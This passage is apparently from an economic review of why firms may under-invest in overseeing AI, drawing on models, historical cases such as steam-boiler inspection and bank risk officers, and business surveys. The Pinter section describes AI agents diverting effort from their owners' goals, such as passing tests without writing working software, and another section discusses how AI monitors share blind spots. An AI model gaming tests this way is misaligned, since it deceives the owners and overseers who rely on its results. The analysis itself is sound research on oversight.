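Choi leaves out two forces that could shift the results in opposite directions. AI might help with monitoring and access control, which would make it safer to deploy. Competition might push a firm to adopt a model that it would have rejected if its rivals had rejected it too.

### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect companies to use AI without adequate oversight. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of having a person check the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether something worked. As the gap between these costs widens, AI can do more and more work that people can't afford to check.

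Combining the two costs gives four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

According to Catalini and colleagues, AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code because users can judge these within seconds. AI agents now take on longer tasks with higher stakes, and more of these fall into the runaway risk zone.

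A firm may profit from automating work that it can't afford to check. Suppose our insurer could answer customers' questions about their policies, and each answer would be worth $12, all of it to the insurer. An AI agent used to cost $20 per answer, so the insurer didn't offer the service. Now the agent costs $2. Having a person check each answer would add $15, so the insurer would lose $5 per answer. Without checks, errors would cost the insurer an average of $5 per answer, leaving a profit of $5.

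Cheaper automation hasn't made it less useful to check the claims that agents already handled, but it has added new work that was never worth the insurer's money to check. It could also make checking more expensive everywhere if companies start competing for the same expert reviewers.

If wrong answers cost only the insurer money, the new service makes everyone better off, even with its answers unchecked. But if they also cost customers $8 on average, for example because people rely on cover they don't have, each answer does $3 more harm than good, and the insurer still offers the service. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the AI's output looks successful on the firm's measures while hidden problems build up.

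If the insurer had to compensate its customers in full, it would lose $3 per answer and drop the service, much as the firm in Choi's model cuts back on AI. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about adoption largely because they make different assumptions about who pays for failures. Which conclusion fits a particular industry therefore depends largely on how much of the damage its firms bear through lost customers, lawsuits and fines.

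### Who will do the checking later?

Catalini and colleagues also argue that the supply of capable human checkers will shrink. Experts usually learn by doing routine work early in their careers. An insurance adjuster who has handled thousands of ordinary water-damage claims notices when the next one is odd. If AI takes over the ordinary claims, the insurer saves junior salaries now but has fewer people who can check the AI ten years later. They call this the "missing junior loop". Experienced staff may speed up the decline by turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

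An individual firm may have little reason to prevent this. If an insurer pays to train a junior adjuster, a competitor can then hire that person away. Each insurer would therefore prefer that others do the training, and the industry could end up with too few experts. But this shortage isn't inevitable. Catalini and colleagues suggest that people could instead practice on AI-simulated cases, which might train them faster than ordinary work did.

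Catalini and colleagues object to the more obvious solution of having AI check AI, because the systems may share blind spots and so create false confidence. Suppose an agent gets 5 percent of claims wrong and a second AI catches 90 percent of these errors. Only 0.5 percent of claims would then contain an undetected error. But if half of the errors come from a weakness that both systems share, the second AI will miss all of those, and the rate of undetected errors will be 2.75 percent. A manager who had tested the checker only on errors that don't come from the shared weakness would underestimate this rate by more than a factor of five.

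The strength of this objection depends on how similar the systems' errors are, and researchers have to test AI review on actual work to find out.

### What follows from assuming that human checking can't scale

The widening gap between what AI can do and what people can check follows almost directly from the assumption that human checking can't scale while automation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose better software cut the cost of checking an answer from $15 to $1. The insurer would then check every answer, because each $1 check would save it $5 in errors. If checking tools improved as quickly as the agents, the runaway risk zone wouldn't need to grow. Catalini and colleagues accept this, and they recommend heavy investment in monitoring tools and training so checking can keep up.

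Their argument about AI checking AI supports the same assumption, since reliable automatic checks would be the easiest way to scale verification. Their argument about the loss of junior training needs a separate assumption, that routine work is the only practical way to become an expert. If that is true, checking will become scarcer as well as failing to scale.

The harm to outsiders arises even when reviewers are easy to hire. Cheaper checking would reduce it but wouldn't remove it. Catalini and colleagues' prediction of underinvestment is therefore more robust than their prediction of a lag.

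### When every firm checks more

The value of oversight to a firm can also depend on what other firms do. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents may divert some of their computing capacity from the work their owners want. A programming agent, for instance, might put effort into passing tests without writing software that works. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes diversion less rewarding for the agent. In the model, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

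Pinter finds that owners don't necessarily buy too little verification, even though part of the benefit goes to other firms, because wages respond. If a single firm verifies more, its agents do more useful work, and it hires people at the going wage to work alongside them. If all firms do this, their competition for workers raises wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so agents, whose objective in this model includes profits as well as test scores, return to some of their diversion. Each owner therefore overestimates what verification will achieve.

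A small coordinated cut in verification would raise people's welfare if there were no risk of a common loss. When that risk exists, more verification also makes a loss less likely, so it could raise or lower welfare overall.

The result is clearer if firms pay for the extra verification by buying slightly less AI capacity. They then have less AI, but a larger share of it does useful work, so useful output stays about the same at an unchanged level of risk. Because agents divert less, the chance of a common loss falls and people are better off. Pinter shows this for a small coordinated shift from the owners' own best choices, provided that the risk of loss doesn't feed back too strongly into further diversion.

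Owners in this model thus spend too little on verification relative to their spending on AI, but a larger verification budget alone might not help. A regulator who only required firms to spend more on checking could miss this.

The wage effect depends on AI agents weighing their employers' profits against their test scores and responding to changes in wages. It is unclear whether real agents behave like this. If they don't, verification doesn't have this disadvantage. Pinter also asked four AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss would be between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. These are guesses by language models about a hypothetical group of software firms, so they are weak evidence of the problem's size.

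### Competition and the company that supplies the model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how competition can lead companies to invest more in safety, although many people worry that it leads them to cut corners. In the paper, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then make their own safety investments and compete for customers. Safety investment here means collecting more data and training the model to make fewer harmful mistakes, so it reduces the need for oversight rather than adding to a firm's capacity for it.

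Accidents cost firms money, for example by damaging their reputations. An insurer whose AI makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. These customers are a gain for the insurer but not for the industry as a whole. Competing firms therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

This doesn't mean that they invest more than is good for the public. Tsoy also compares their investment with a broader measure that adds consumers' benefits from the products to the industry's profits. Firms exceed the best level on this measure too if

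γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With γ = 0.8, three firms are enough, but with γ = 0.5 it takes eight. The measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, however, and the model doesn't cover catastrophic risks. It therefore can't rule out underinvestment in cases such as wrongly refused insurance claims, where customers bear much of the cost.

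Adding competitors does not always improve safety either. With more rivals, each firm sells less and gains less from lowering its costs, so it has less reason to invest. Total safety investment can fall as a result.

The provider may invest too little in safety because its work benefits every firm that uses the model, but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more safety work, but each negotiates separately, so nobody arranges it. They can do some of the training themselves, but several firms may then pay separately for improvements that the provider could have made once. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more if firms pay a subscription than if they pay for usage.

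This adds a second source of underinvestment for an insurer that rents its AI agents. Even if the insurer pays for every mistake the agents make, the company best placed to prevent those mistakes may not find it worthwhile.

### Which models predict a lag, and which underinvestment

Most of these models describe a single decision or period, so nothing in them changes over time and they cannot predict that oversight will lag behind AI use. Their predictions about underinvestment in oversight depend mainly on who bears the losses.

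| Model | Does oversight lag behind AI? | Do firms underinvest in oversight? | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Loeb | No prediction | No | The firm bears the whole loss and estimates it correctly |
| Gordon and colleagues | No prediction | Yes, from society's point of view | Outsiders bear part of the loss |
| Choi | The basic model assumes it; the extension predicts a gap that can last | Not from the firm's point of view; relative to its AI, yes, if attacks also hurt outsiders | Access controls are costly to change, and more capable AI gets more authority |
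| Catalini and colleagues | Yes, and the gap widens | Yes, from society's point of view | Human checking can't scale, and outsiders bear part of the harm |
| Pinter | No prediction | Yes, relative to spending on AI; unclear for verification alone | Diversion creates a risk for all firms, and wages respond to verification |
| Tsoy | No prediction | Generally not the competing firms, judged by industry profit; possibly the provider | Accidents cost the firms that use the model, and fees return only part of the benefit to the provider |

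## How oversight developed for steam boilers, banks and computer networks

The histories of steam boilers, banks and computer networks give some idea of how long oversight takes to catch up with a new technology, and show what made firms act.

### Steamboats

When American steamboats exploded, they were usually at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires lit during stops so that they could leave quickly, but the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level could then fall until the fire heated bare metal, which weakened and burst. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), engineers on the western rivers, some with only three months' training, knew that low water was dangerous but did not understand why.

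According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended boiler safety rules as early as 1817, but Congress acted only after disasters. When an explosion killed some 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society, to study the problem. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the idea that water in a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Few people on the rivers learned of this until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the study.

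In April 1838 a steamboat explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety law that year. It required two inspections a year but didn't say what inspectors should check. Boat owners paid inspectors $5 a visit, the inspectors' only income from the work, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. A second law, in 1852, put inspectors on the government's payroll. Every year they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. They could also order repairs and license engineers.

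Langlois and colleagues estimated how many miles passengers and crew traveled on the western rivers, which makes it possible to compare accident rates. These are averages of their yearly figures:

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1833–1837 | 2.3 | 22 |
| 1839–1843 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1848–1852 | 0.8 | 11 |
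| 1853–1860 | 0.2 | 3 |

The explosion rate halved after the 1838 law, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect from that law in a regression that allowed for the long-run trend, the age of the boats and crowding. They did find a large effect from the 1852 law. Their projection of the earlier trend implies about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but only 47 happened. The actual rate was 77 percent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 percent below it in 1860, so the law may partly have sped up improvements that were coming anyway. A new pump that kept working while the boat was stopped may also explain some of the drop, since many owners installed it shortly before 1852.

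Steamboat explosions killed 30 people in 1825 and 256 in 1850, but travel had grown more than thirtyfold, so the risk of death per mile fell by almost three-quarters. Boat builders and crews were learning to manage boilers long before effective inspection began. Formal oversight came late, but it's less clear that the ability to run boilers safely lagged behind their use.

Steamboat traffic grew by 33 percent in the four years before the 1852 inspection law and 29 percent in the four years after, so inspection may not have made steamboats much more profitable. Owners did see some benefit, since they lobbied for the licensing of engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have stopped rivals from saving money by hiring unqualified engineers.

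### Factory boilers and their insurers

Factory boilers went without similar inspection for much longer, even though there were hundreds of them for every boiler on water in 1869, according to Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions*. In Britain, private inspection came before any law. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes how the engineer William Fairbairn founded an inspection association in Manchester in 1855, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. He invited 635 steam users, and 271 joined.

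Some boiler owners stayed out of the association because it paid nothing if a boiler burst after passing inspection. From 1859, insurers offered inspection and compensation together. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, but it was losing business and began offering a similar guarantee in 1864. Many owners bought as little as £100 of cover to get a cheap inspection, and insurers with so little at stake sometimes skipped the inspection.

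Recorded explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s to 248 in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s, and deaths rose from 209 to 710 over the same period. Better records and the growing number of boilers explain part of this, but Bartrip found that deaths grew faster than steam power. Private inspection evidently covered too few boilers to reverse the trend. Parliament considered compulsory inspection in 1869 and 1870, but the private inspection companies lobbied against it and the bills failed. According to Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, France had meanwhile chosen government safety standards, so Britain's delay was at least partly a political choice.

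In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began combining insurance with inspection in 1866. Fifty years later, Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* put the cost of inspection at about half of boiler insurers' premium income. The other half had to cover claims, commissions and administration, so insurers probably spent more on preventing explosions than on paying for them. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects, about 11 percent of them dangerous. Fitch believed that cutting inspection would raise losses by more than it saved, but gave no figures to prove it.

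Explosions remained common among uninsured boilers, and perhaps among insured ones. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in 1880. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, counts more than 2,000 explosions over the following decade. Typical boiler pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

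In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts soon adopted boiler rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code, over the objections of some manufacturers and railroad managers. ASME says 49 states eventually wrote parts of the code into law. It calls the resulting safety record outstanding but gives no explosion counts to compare with those from before the code.

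The Manchester association's full name listed "economy in the application of steam" as an aim alongside safety, and Fairbairn wanted inspectors to record how well engines performed. This suggests inspection could make steam power more profitable, but doesn't show how often it did.

### Chief risk officers and the 2008 crisis

While boiler inspectors look for rust and cracks, a bank's risk managers have to restrain colleagues, some of whom earn bonuses from bets that make a little money in most years and occasionally lose a fortune. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tested whether banks lost less when their risk managers had more standing. It covered 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78 percent of US banking assets at the end of 2007.

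From company filings, they collected six facts about each bank for each year from 1994 to 2009:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole company;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay;
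- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

They combined these into an index using principal component analysis, which weights the features so that one score captures as much of the variation among banks as possible. The weights therefore depend on which features tend to occur together, not on which ones prevent losses.

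The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7 percent. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had about 11 percent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over 1995–2010, when a bank's own score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was about 13 percent lower the next year. For a bank with average tail risk, that means roughly 4.1 percent instead of 4.7.

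Cautious banks might choose both strong risk managers and safer investments. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes permanent differences in culture, but a bank could become more cautious during that time. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used the part of each bank's score that they could predict from changes at other banks of similar size. The relationship remained, and they concluded that changing appetites for risk couldn't explain all of it. It remains unclear how banks with stronger risk managers avoided losses. They seemed to own fewer risky mortgage securities, but this difference disappeared after a fuller adjustment for bank size.

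The share of the banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40 percent in 1994 to 100 percent by 2008. The average score rose most in 2000, after heavy losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 and a 1999 law that let banks enter riskier businesses. Yet the banks that had suffered most in 1998 didn't strengthen their risk management more than the others did, which suggests that firms don't reliably learn from their own failures. Appointing a risk officer also didn't guarantee that the officer had much authority. Even in 2009, fewer than half of the banks had one among their five highest-paid executives.

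Higher scores went with higher profits relative to assets, especially during the crisis. In calm years, however, scores were unrelated to share returns, so a chief executive who cared mainly about the share price would have had little reason to strengthen risk management in 2005. One would expect this pattern if the main benefit of oversight is preventing losses. The study doesn't show whether banks with strong controls gained more from taking additional risk, as they would if controls and risk-taking were complements.

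### The audits that followed Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 covers internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments. Managers must assess these controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must check the assessment. Coates (2025) pointed out in testimony to Congress that companies had such controls long before the act. The law mostly added outside scrutiny.

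*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, looked at 98 companies between 2019 and 2023. Audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company became subject to the outside check. An earlier study found increases of more than 50 percent between 2004 and 2007. The smaller increase probably reflects both experience and a 2007 change in auditing standards that removed unnecessary procedures.

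Companies' internal costs are harder to measure, because the staff and software involved also do other work. GAO cites a survey in which these costs averaged about $700,000 a year at companies with one location and $1.6 million at those with ten or more. Spending on AI oversight is likely to be similarly hard to identify in a company's accounts.

The audits catch some problems but miss many. In one study that GAO reviewed, auditors had warned about weak controls at only 34 percent of companies that later had to correct their accounts. They had approved the controls at the other 66 percent and changed their opinion once the problem was public. Companies exempt from the outside check don't always do worse. Between 2014 and 2016, 2.5 percent of small exempt companies made major corrections each year, compared with 2.7 percent of the mid-sized companies that were required to have the check. The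 rate was 4 percent among newly listed "emerging growth" companies, which are also exempt, but these are younger and may make more mistakes anyway.

In 2011, accountants at the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the outside check's benefits to investors outweighed its costs (Claims Journal, 2011). GAO also found studies in which lighter requirements for newly listed companies made investors less certain about them and raised the cost of capital. However, Allen (2025) told Congress that the check may reduce innovation at young companies. Requiring it could therefore be worthwhile on average but still too demanding for some firms.

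### Breach laws and computer security

Organized computer security also followed attacks. A self-spreading program disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, and the US government responded by funding an emergency response center at Carnegie Mellon University. After hackers stole money through its payment system, Citicorp appointed a chief information security officer in 1995, whom many people regard as the first.

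Laws came later. Between 2003 and 2018, all 50 US states passed breach-notification laws, which require a firm to tell people when it has lost control of their data (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*). *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) contrasts them with rules that require precautions, as the 1852 steamboat law did. A notification law leaves the precautions to the firm but makes failure more embarrassing and expensive.

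Researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws reduced breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood compared changes in states that had passed a law with changes in states that hadn't yet, and found no fall in the number or size of breaches. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, used the same general method and found that firms had significantly fewer breaches afterward.

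The comparison is difficult for two reasons. Notification laws make firms disclose breaches they would otherwise have kept secret, so recorded breaches can rise even when actual breaches fall. Also, an Ohio retailer with customers in California had to obey California's law years before Ohio had one, which makes the difference between the two groups of states less clear.

In interviews by Gordon and colleagues, executives gave little weight to outsiders' losses. This is still better evidence that firms underinvested in security than growing budgets or a fall in breaches would be. Budgets could have grown because the number of attacks and the amount of data at risk were growing, and even a clear fall in breaches wouldn't show whether the extra security was worth its cost.

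### How long the lags were, and what ended them

| Case | Use or early growth | Early organized oversight | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western steamboats | Fatal explosions by the 1820s | Weak federal inspection, 1838 | Government-paid inspection with pressure tests, 1852 |
| British factory boilers | High-pressure boilers from the early 1800s | Private inspection, 1855 | Boiler Explosions Act, 1882 |
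| US factory boilers | Widespread by the 1860s | Inspection tied to insurance, 1866 | National code, 1915 |
| Large US banks | Already large in 1994 | Chief risk officers at 40 percent, 1994 | Chief risk officers at all, 2008 |
| Computer networks | Most firms went online in the 1990s | State breach laws from 2003 | Laws in all 50 states, 2018 |

The length of each lag depends heavily on which milestone marks its end. Steamboat inspection began under an 1838 law, but it did not measurably reduce explosions until a second law 14 years later. The second law differed mainly in that it gave inspectors a useful test and stopped boat owners from paying them.

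Liability did little to speed up oversight. The 1838 law made an explosion evidence of negligence, but few people sued, partly because many boat owners had too little money to pay damages. In Britain, an injured worker couldn't win compensation if a fellow employee had caused the accident. Insurers did more because they paid for explosions, though only for the boilers they covered and only up to their policy limits.

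These cases are well known because boilers exploded, banks failed and hackers stole data. Official inquiries and historians less often study technologies that firms learned to oversee in time, so the sample probably exaggerates how long oversight usually takes. The cases are also too few, and their lags too varied, to reliably calculate a typical delay for AI. The lags range from about a decade to half a century.

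The people who oversaw boilers also had time to catch up. The western steamboat engine had reached its basic form by about 1840, and builders then spent decades making small improvements to it. A company that rents an AI model, by contrast, may get a new version several times a year. Fitch thought rapid industrial change was one reason the United States had more boiler accidents than England.

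## What business censuses and company records show

Statistical offices in the United States and Europe now regularly survey businesses about their use of AI, but they ask much less about oversight. The closest evidence comes from a survey of American factories, where some plants seem to have lost monitoring practices after adopting AI.

### How many businesses use AI

In late September and early October 2026, 24.6 percent of US businesses used AI, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charted the same survey by company size and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI.

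About 20 percent of European Union firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, cited in *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (Cyprus Mail, 2025). In Britain, the share among firms of that size rose from around 12 percent in late 2023 to around 35 percent in June 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (Office for National Statistics, 2026).

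These rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until October 2025, the US survey asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out marketing and accounting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the rate rose from about 10 to 17 percent when the Census Bureau asked about any business function instead. The European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

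Other methods give higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. Payment records in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) show that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026.

The share of firms using AI is also a poor guide to how much oversight they need, because a bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer whose AI agents settle 10,000 claims a week. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 57 percent of US firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 10 percent of British firms with AI told the ONS that they used it extensively.

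### What the surveys ask about oversight

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) included extra questions about AI from November 2025 to February 2026. In one, firms report what they changed in order to use AI. They can tick staff training, hiring, equipment, cloud services, data management, new workflows and help from vendors. No question or answer option covers monitoring AI, auditing it or responding when it fails.

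An insurer that had designed a procedure for reviewing its AI agents' decisions would probably tick "Developed new workflows", but an insurer that had only told its staff to draft letters with a chatbot might tick it too. The questionnaire lists quality control and legal compliance only as functions in which a firm might use AI.

For the British government's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026), interviewers telephoned 3,500 firms in spring 2025 and asked those using AI how much human input or checking its output received. About 67 percent answered "significant", 17 percent "some" and 10 percent "a little", while 2 percent said none.

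Oversight looks almost universal in these answers partly because "input or checking" is a broad category. An employee who tells a chatbot what to write and then edits the result has provided both. About 85 percent of the firms with AI used it to generate text or for similar language tasks, while only 7 percent used agents. Reading a blog post before publishing it is easy, and a firm that does so may still be unable to keep up with agents that make thousands of decisions.

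The department also commissioned longer interviews with 100 of the firms. Most said someone always reviewed the AI's output, but this was usually the person who had used the AI. Only a few had a specific procedure, typically a checklist. This suggests that much of the checking was work people did case by case rather than something lasting that the firm had built.

Official surveys are adding questions about firms' AI policies. The October 2026 edition of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) has a section on AI usage policies that the first edition lacked. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) also added questions on internal AI policies. A firm's policy may state who is responsible for checking AI, but that person may lack the time or skill to do it. No official survey appears to cover whether firms audit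 their AI or can respond when it fails.

Some firms may not know how much AI use they would have to oversee. The ONS found large businesses much more likely than small ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI. It also found that 55 percent of employees used AI for work or education, while 35 percent of businesses reported using it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but part of the difference probably comes from staff using AI tools on their own initiative. The British government's interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology at each firm, so their survey would miss such use too.

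Official surveys can therefore show how fast AI use is growing, but not whether oversight lags behind it. The British question on checking provides only one data point, from when few firms used agents.

### AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed picture of what happens inside businesses that adopt AI. The researchers worked with the Census Bureau to add AI questions to a 2021 survey that manufacturers must answer by law. About 68 percent of plants responded, whereas only about 10 percent of businesses answered the Bureau's voluntary AI questions in 2025 and 2026. The main sample covers about 28,500 plants. When it is weighted to represent all US manufacturing, 22.8 percent of plants used some AI.

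The survey asked about AI in six functions, such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and about specific technologies, such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. McElheran and colleagues scored each answer as yes or no, leaving out technologies that a plant was only testing. They then put the answers on a common scale and added them up into an AI index. The index is measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much plants typically differ from the average.

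Each additional standard deviation of AI at a plant went with about 10 percent more value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other bought-in inputs). But AI-using plants also tend to be large. When McElheran and colleagues compared plants of similar size, industry, management, equipment and workforce education, each additional standard deviation of AI went with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity (TFP).

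Better-run plants may adopt AI sooner, which would hide part of any productivity loss it causes. To deal with this, McElheran and colleagues used an instrument, which is something that makes plants use more AI but shouldn't affect their productivity in any other way. About 12 percent of plants said in the survey that a lack of AI expertise had prevented or delayed their AI use, and the instrument is not having reported this obstacle.

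The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Plants that didn't report a shortage of AI expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index than similar plants that did.
2. Their value added was about 6 percent lower, for the same number of workers.
3. If the extra AI caused the whole difference, a full standard deviation of AI would have about twelve times the effect, because 0.083 is about a twelfth of 1. On the logarithmic scale used in the regressions, that means a fall in labor productivity of more than half.

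The estimated loss in total factor productivity (TFP), which also accounts for capital, is about 44 percent. Profits fell by about $11 million, roughly the annual profit of an average plant in the sample.

The 44 percent loss applies to plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the expertise, which were about 3 percent of the sample. McElheran and colleagues don't present it as a general effect of AI, and it would be hard to believe as one. These plants were more likely than average to belong to a company with several plants, but much less likely to be highly digitalized, so they may have lacked good data for the AI to learn from. Companies that would have adopted AI anyway, and hired the experts they needed, probably did better.

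The multiplication by twelve also magnifies any flaw in the instrument. Managers who report a shortage of AI skills may have thought hardest about AI and also run slightly better plants. If better management made their plants just 1 percent more productive, the method would show an apparent AI loss of about 11 percent.

McElheran and colleagues looked for such a flaw in two groups where expertise made no clear difference to AI use: workshops that make small custom orders and single-plant companies. If the instrument affects productivity only through AI use, it should be unrelated to productivity in these groups. They found no significant relationship in either, which is reassuring. But the margins of error are wide enough to include the 6 percent difference found in the full sample, so the check can't rule out a serious problem.

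### Did early adopters recover?

A second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms over time. McElheran and colleagues assumed that almost none of them used AI in 2012 and compared how each firm's performance had changed by 2017. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between firms. The later growth figures cover only firms that survived until 2021.

| Comparison | Businesses | Result for one standard deviation more AI |
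|---|---|---|
| Similar plants, 2021 | About 28,500 plants | TFP 1.33 percent lower |
| Instrument, 2021 | The same plants, but mainly reflecting about 3 percent of them | TFP about 44 percent lower |
| Change within firms, 2012–2017 | About 55,000 firms | Productivity about 2 percent lower |
| Growth after adoption, 2017–2021 | About 55,000 firms | Employment growth 0.8 points higher, sales growth 0.5 points and labor productivity growth 0.3 points |

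An early loss followed by faster growth fits a J-curve. But growth of 0.3 percentage points over four years would recover less than a fifth of a 2 percent loss, although the two productivity measures differ somewhat. The figures for later growth also leave out firms that closed, some perhaps because their AI projects failed. McElheran and colleagues say they can't tell when the average adopter's gains exceed its early loss.

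Young firms did better than old ones throughout. In companies with several plants, the plants that had not adopted AI also seemed to gain from its use elsewhere in the company. Their labor productivity was about 40 percent higher in the instrumental-variable estimate. A company might therefore accept losses at one plant so that its other plants can learn from it.

### The monitoring that older plants lost

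The finding closest to oversight concerns plants at least 25 years old. The average plant in the sample was more than 28, so these plants aren't unusual. The survey measured their "structured management", or how far they ran on set routines, such as reviewing performance indicators like the defect rate every week, setting production targets and making sure that workers know them. The measure also covers how the plant promotes and rewards people.

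According to McElheran and colleagues, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use reduced structured management at these old plants by 0.83 standard deviations. The drop was mainly in monitoring and targets, especially non-managers' reviews of performance indicators and employees' awareness of targets. They infer that the plants dropped practices that had helped them use factory-floor workers' knowledge.

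If so, AI adoption reduced companies' existing monitoring of production, which is worse than the delay in oversight that the lag theory predicts.

The 0.83 is how much worse old plants did than younger ones, with a wide margin of error from about 0.05 to 1.6. Younger plants had an estimated rise of 0.12, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Together, the estimates imply a fall of about 0.71 at old plants.

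The same calculation matters more for the two individual practices, reviews by non-managers and awareness of targets. On the scale used for these, the estimated change at old plants was about 0.29 lower than at younger plants for both practices. But younger plants had estimated rises of 0.17 for reviews and 0.25 for awareness, so the estimated change at old plants was about −0.11 and −0.04. Much of the gap seems to come from younger plants doing more of this monitoring, so the evidence that old plants cut it back is weaker than the evidence for a fall in structured management overall.

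McElheran and colleagues calculate that lost management practices could explain about half of the old plants' estimated 68 percent TFP loss. They take the effect of structured management on productivity mainly from an experiment in Indian factories. Applying it to the 0.83 fall in structured management gives a loss of 32 percent.

But percentage losses don't add up like this. A plant that has lost 32 percent of its productivity must lose another 53 percent of what remains before it is down 68 percent. On the logarithmic scale the regressions use, management explains about 35 percent of the loss, close to the "roughly one-third" in the April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. Either way, the estimate relies on an effect measured in a different country and applied to a small group of American plants.

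It's also possible that the plants needed less monitoring by people. Their workforces shrank along with their routines, and software may have taken over some of what workers used to report in meetings. But if the software had done this as well as the workers, productivity probably wouldn't have fallen so far. McElheran and colleagues think the plants lost know-how that the AI didn't replace, at least at first.

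### From factory monitoring to AI oversight

The decline was in monitoring of production, and the survey did not cover whether plants monitored the AI itself. Monitoring production can also reveal AI errors. If a machine-vision system starts passing cracked parts, workers who review returns and defects every week may notice within days, even if no one has assigned them to oversee the AI. A plant that stops those reviews because it has the vision system may learn of the problem only from its customers. The survey can't show whether this happened, but the possibility gives companies a reason to check, before dropping a routine, whether it would catch AI errors.

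Most of the AI in the survey was also simpler than the agents companies use now. It made predictions from factory data, and the survey predates ChatGPT. An agent that can write to customers or move money may need more oversight, but it could also help prepare the performance reviews that old plants stopped doing.

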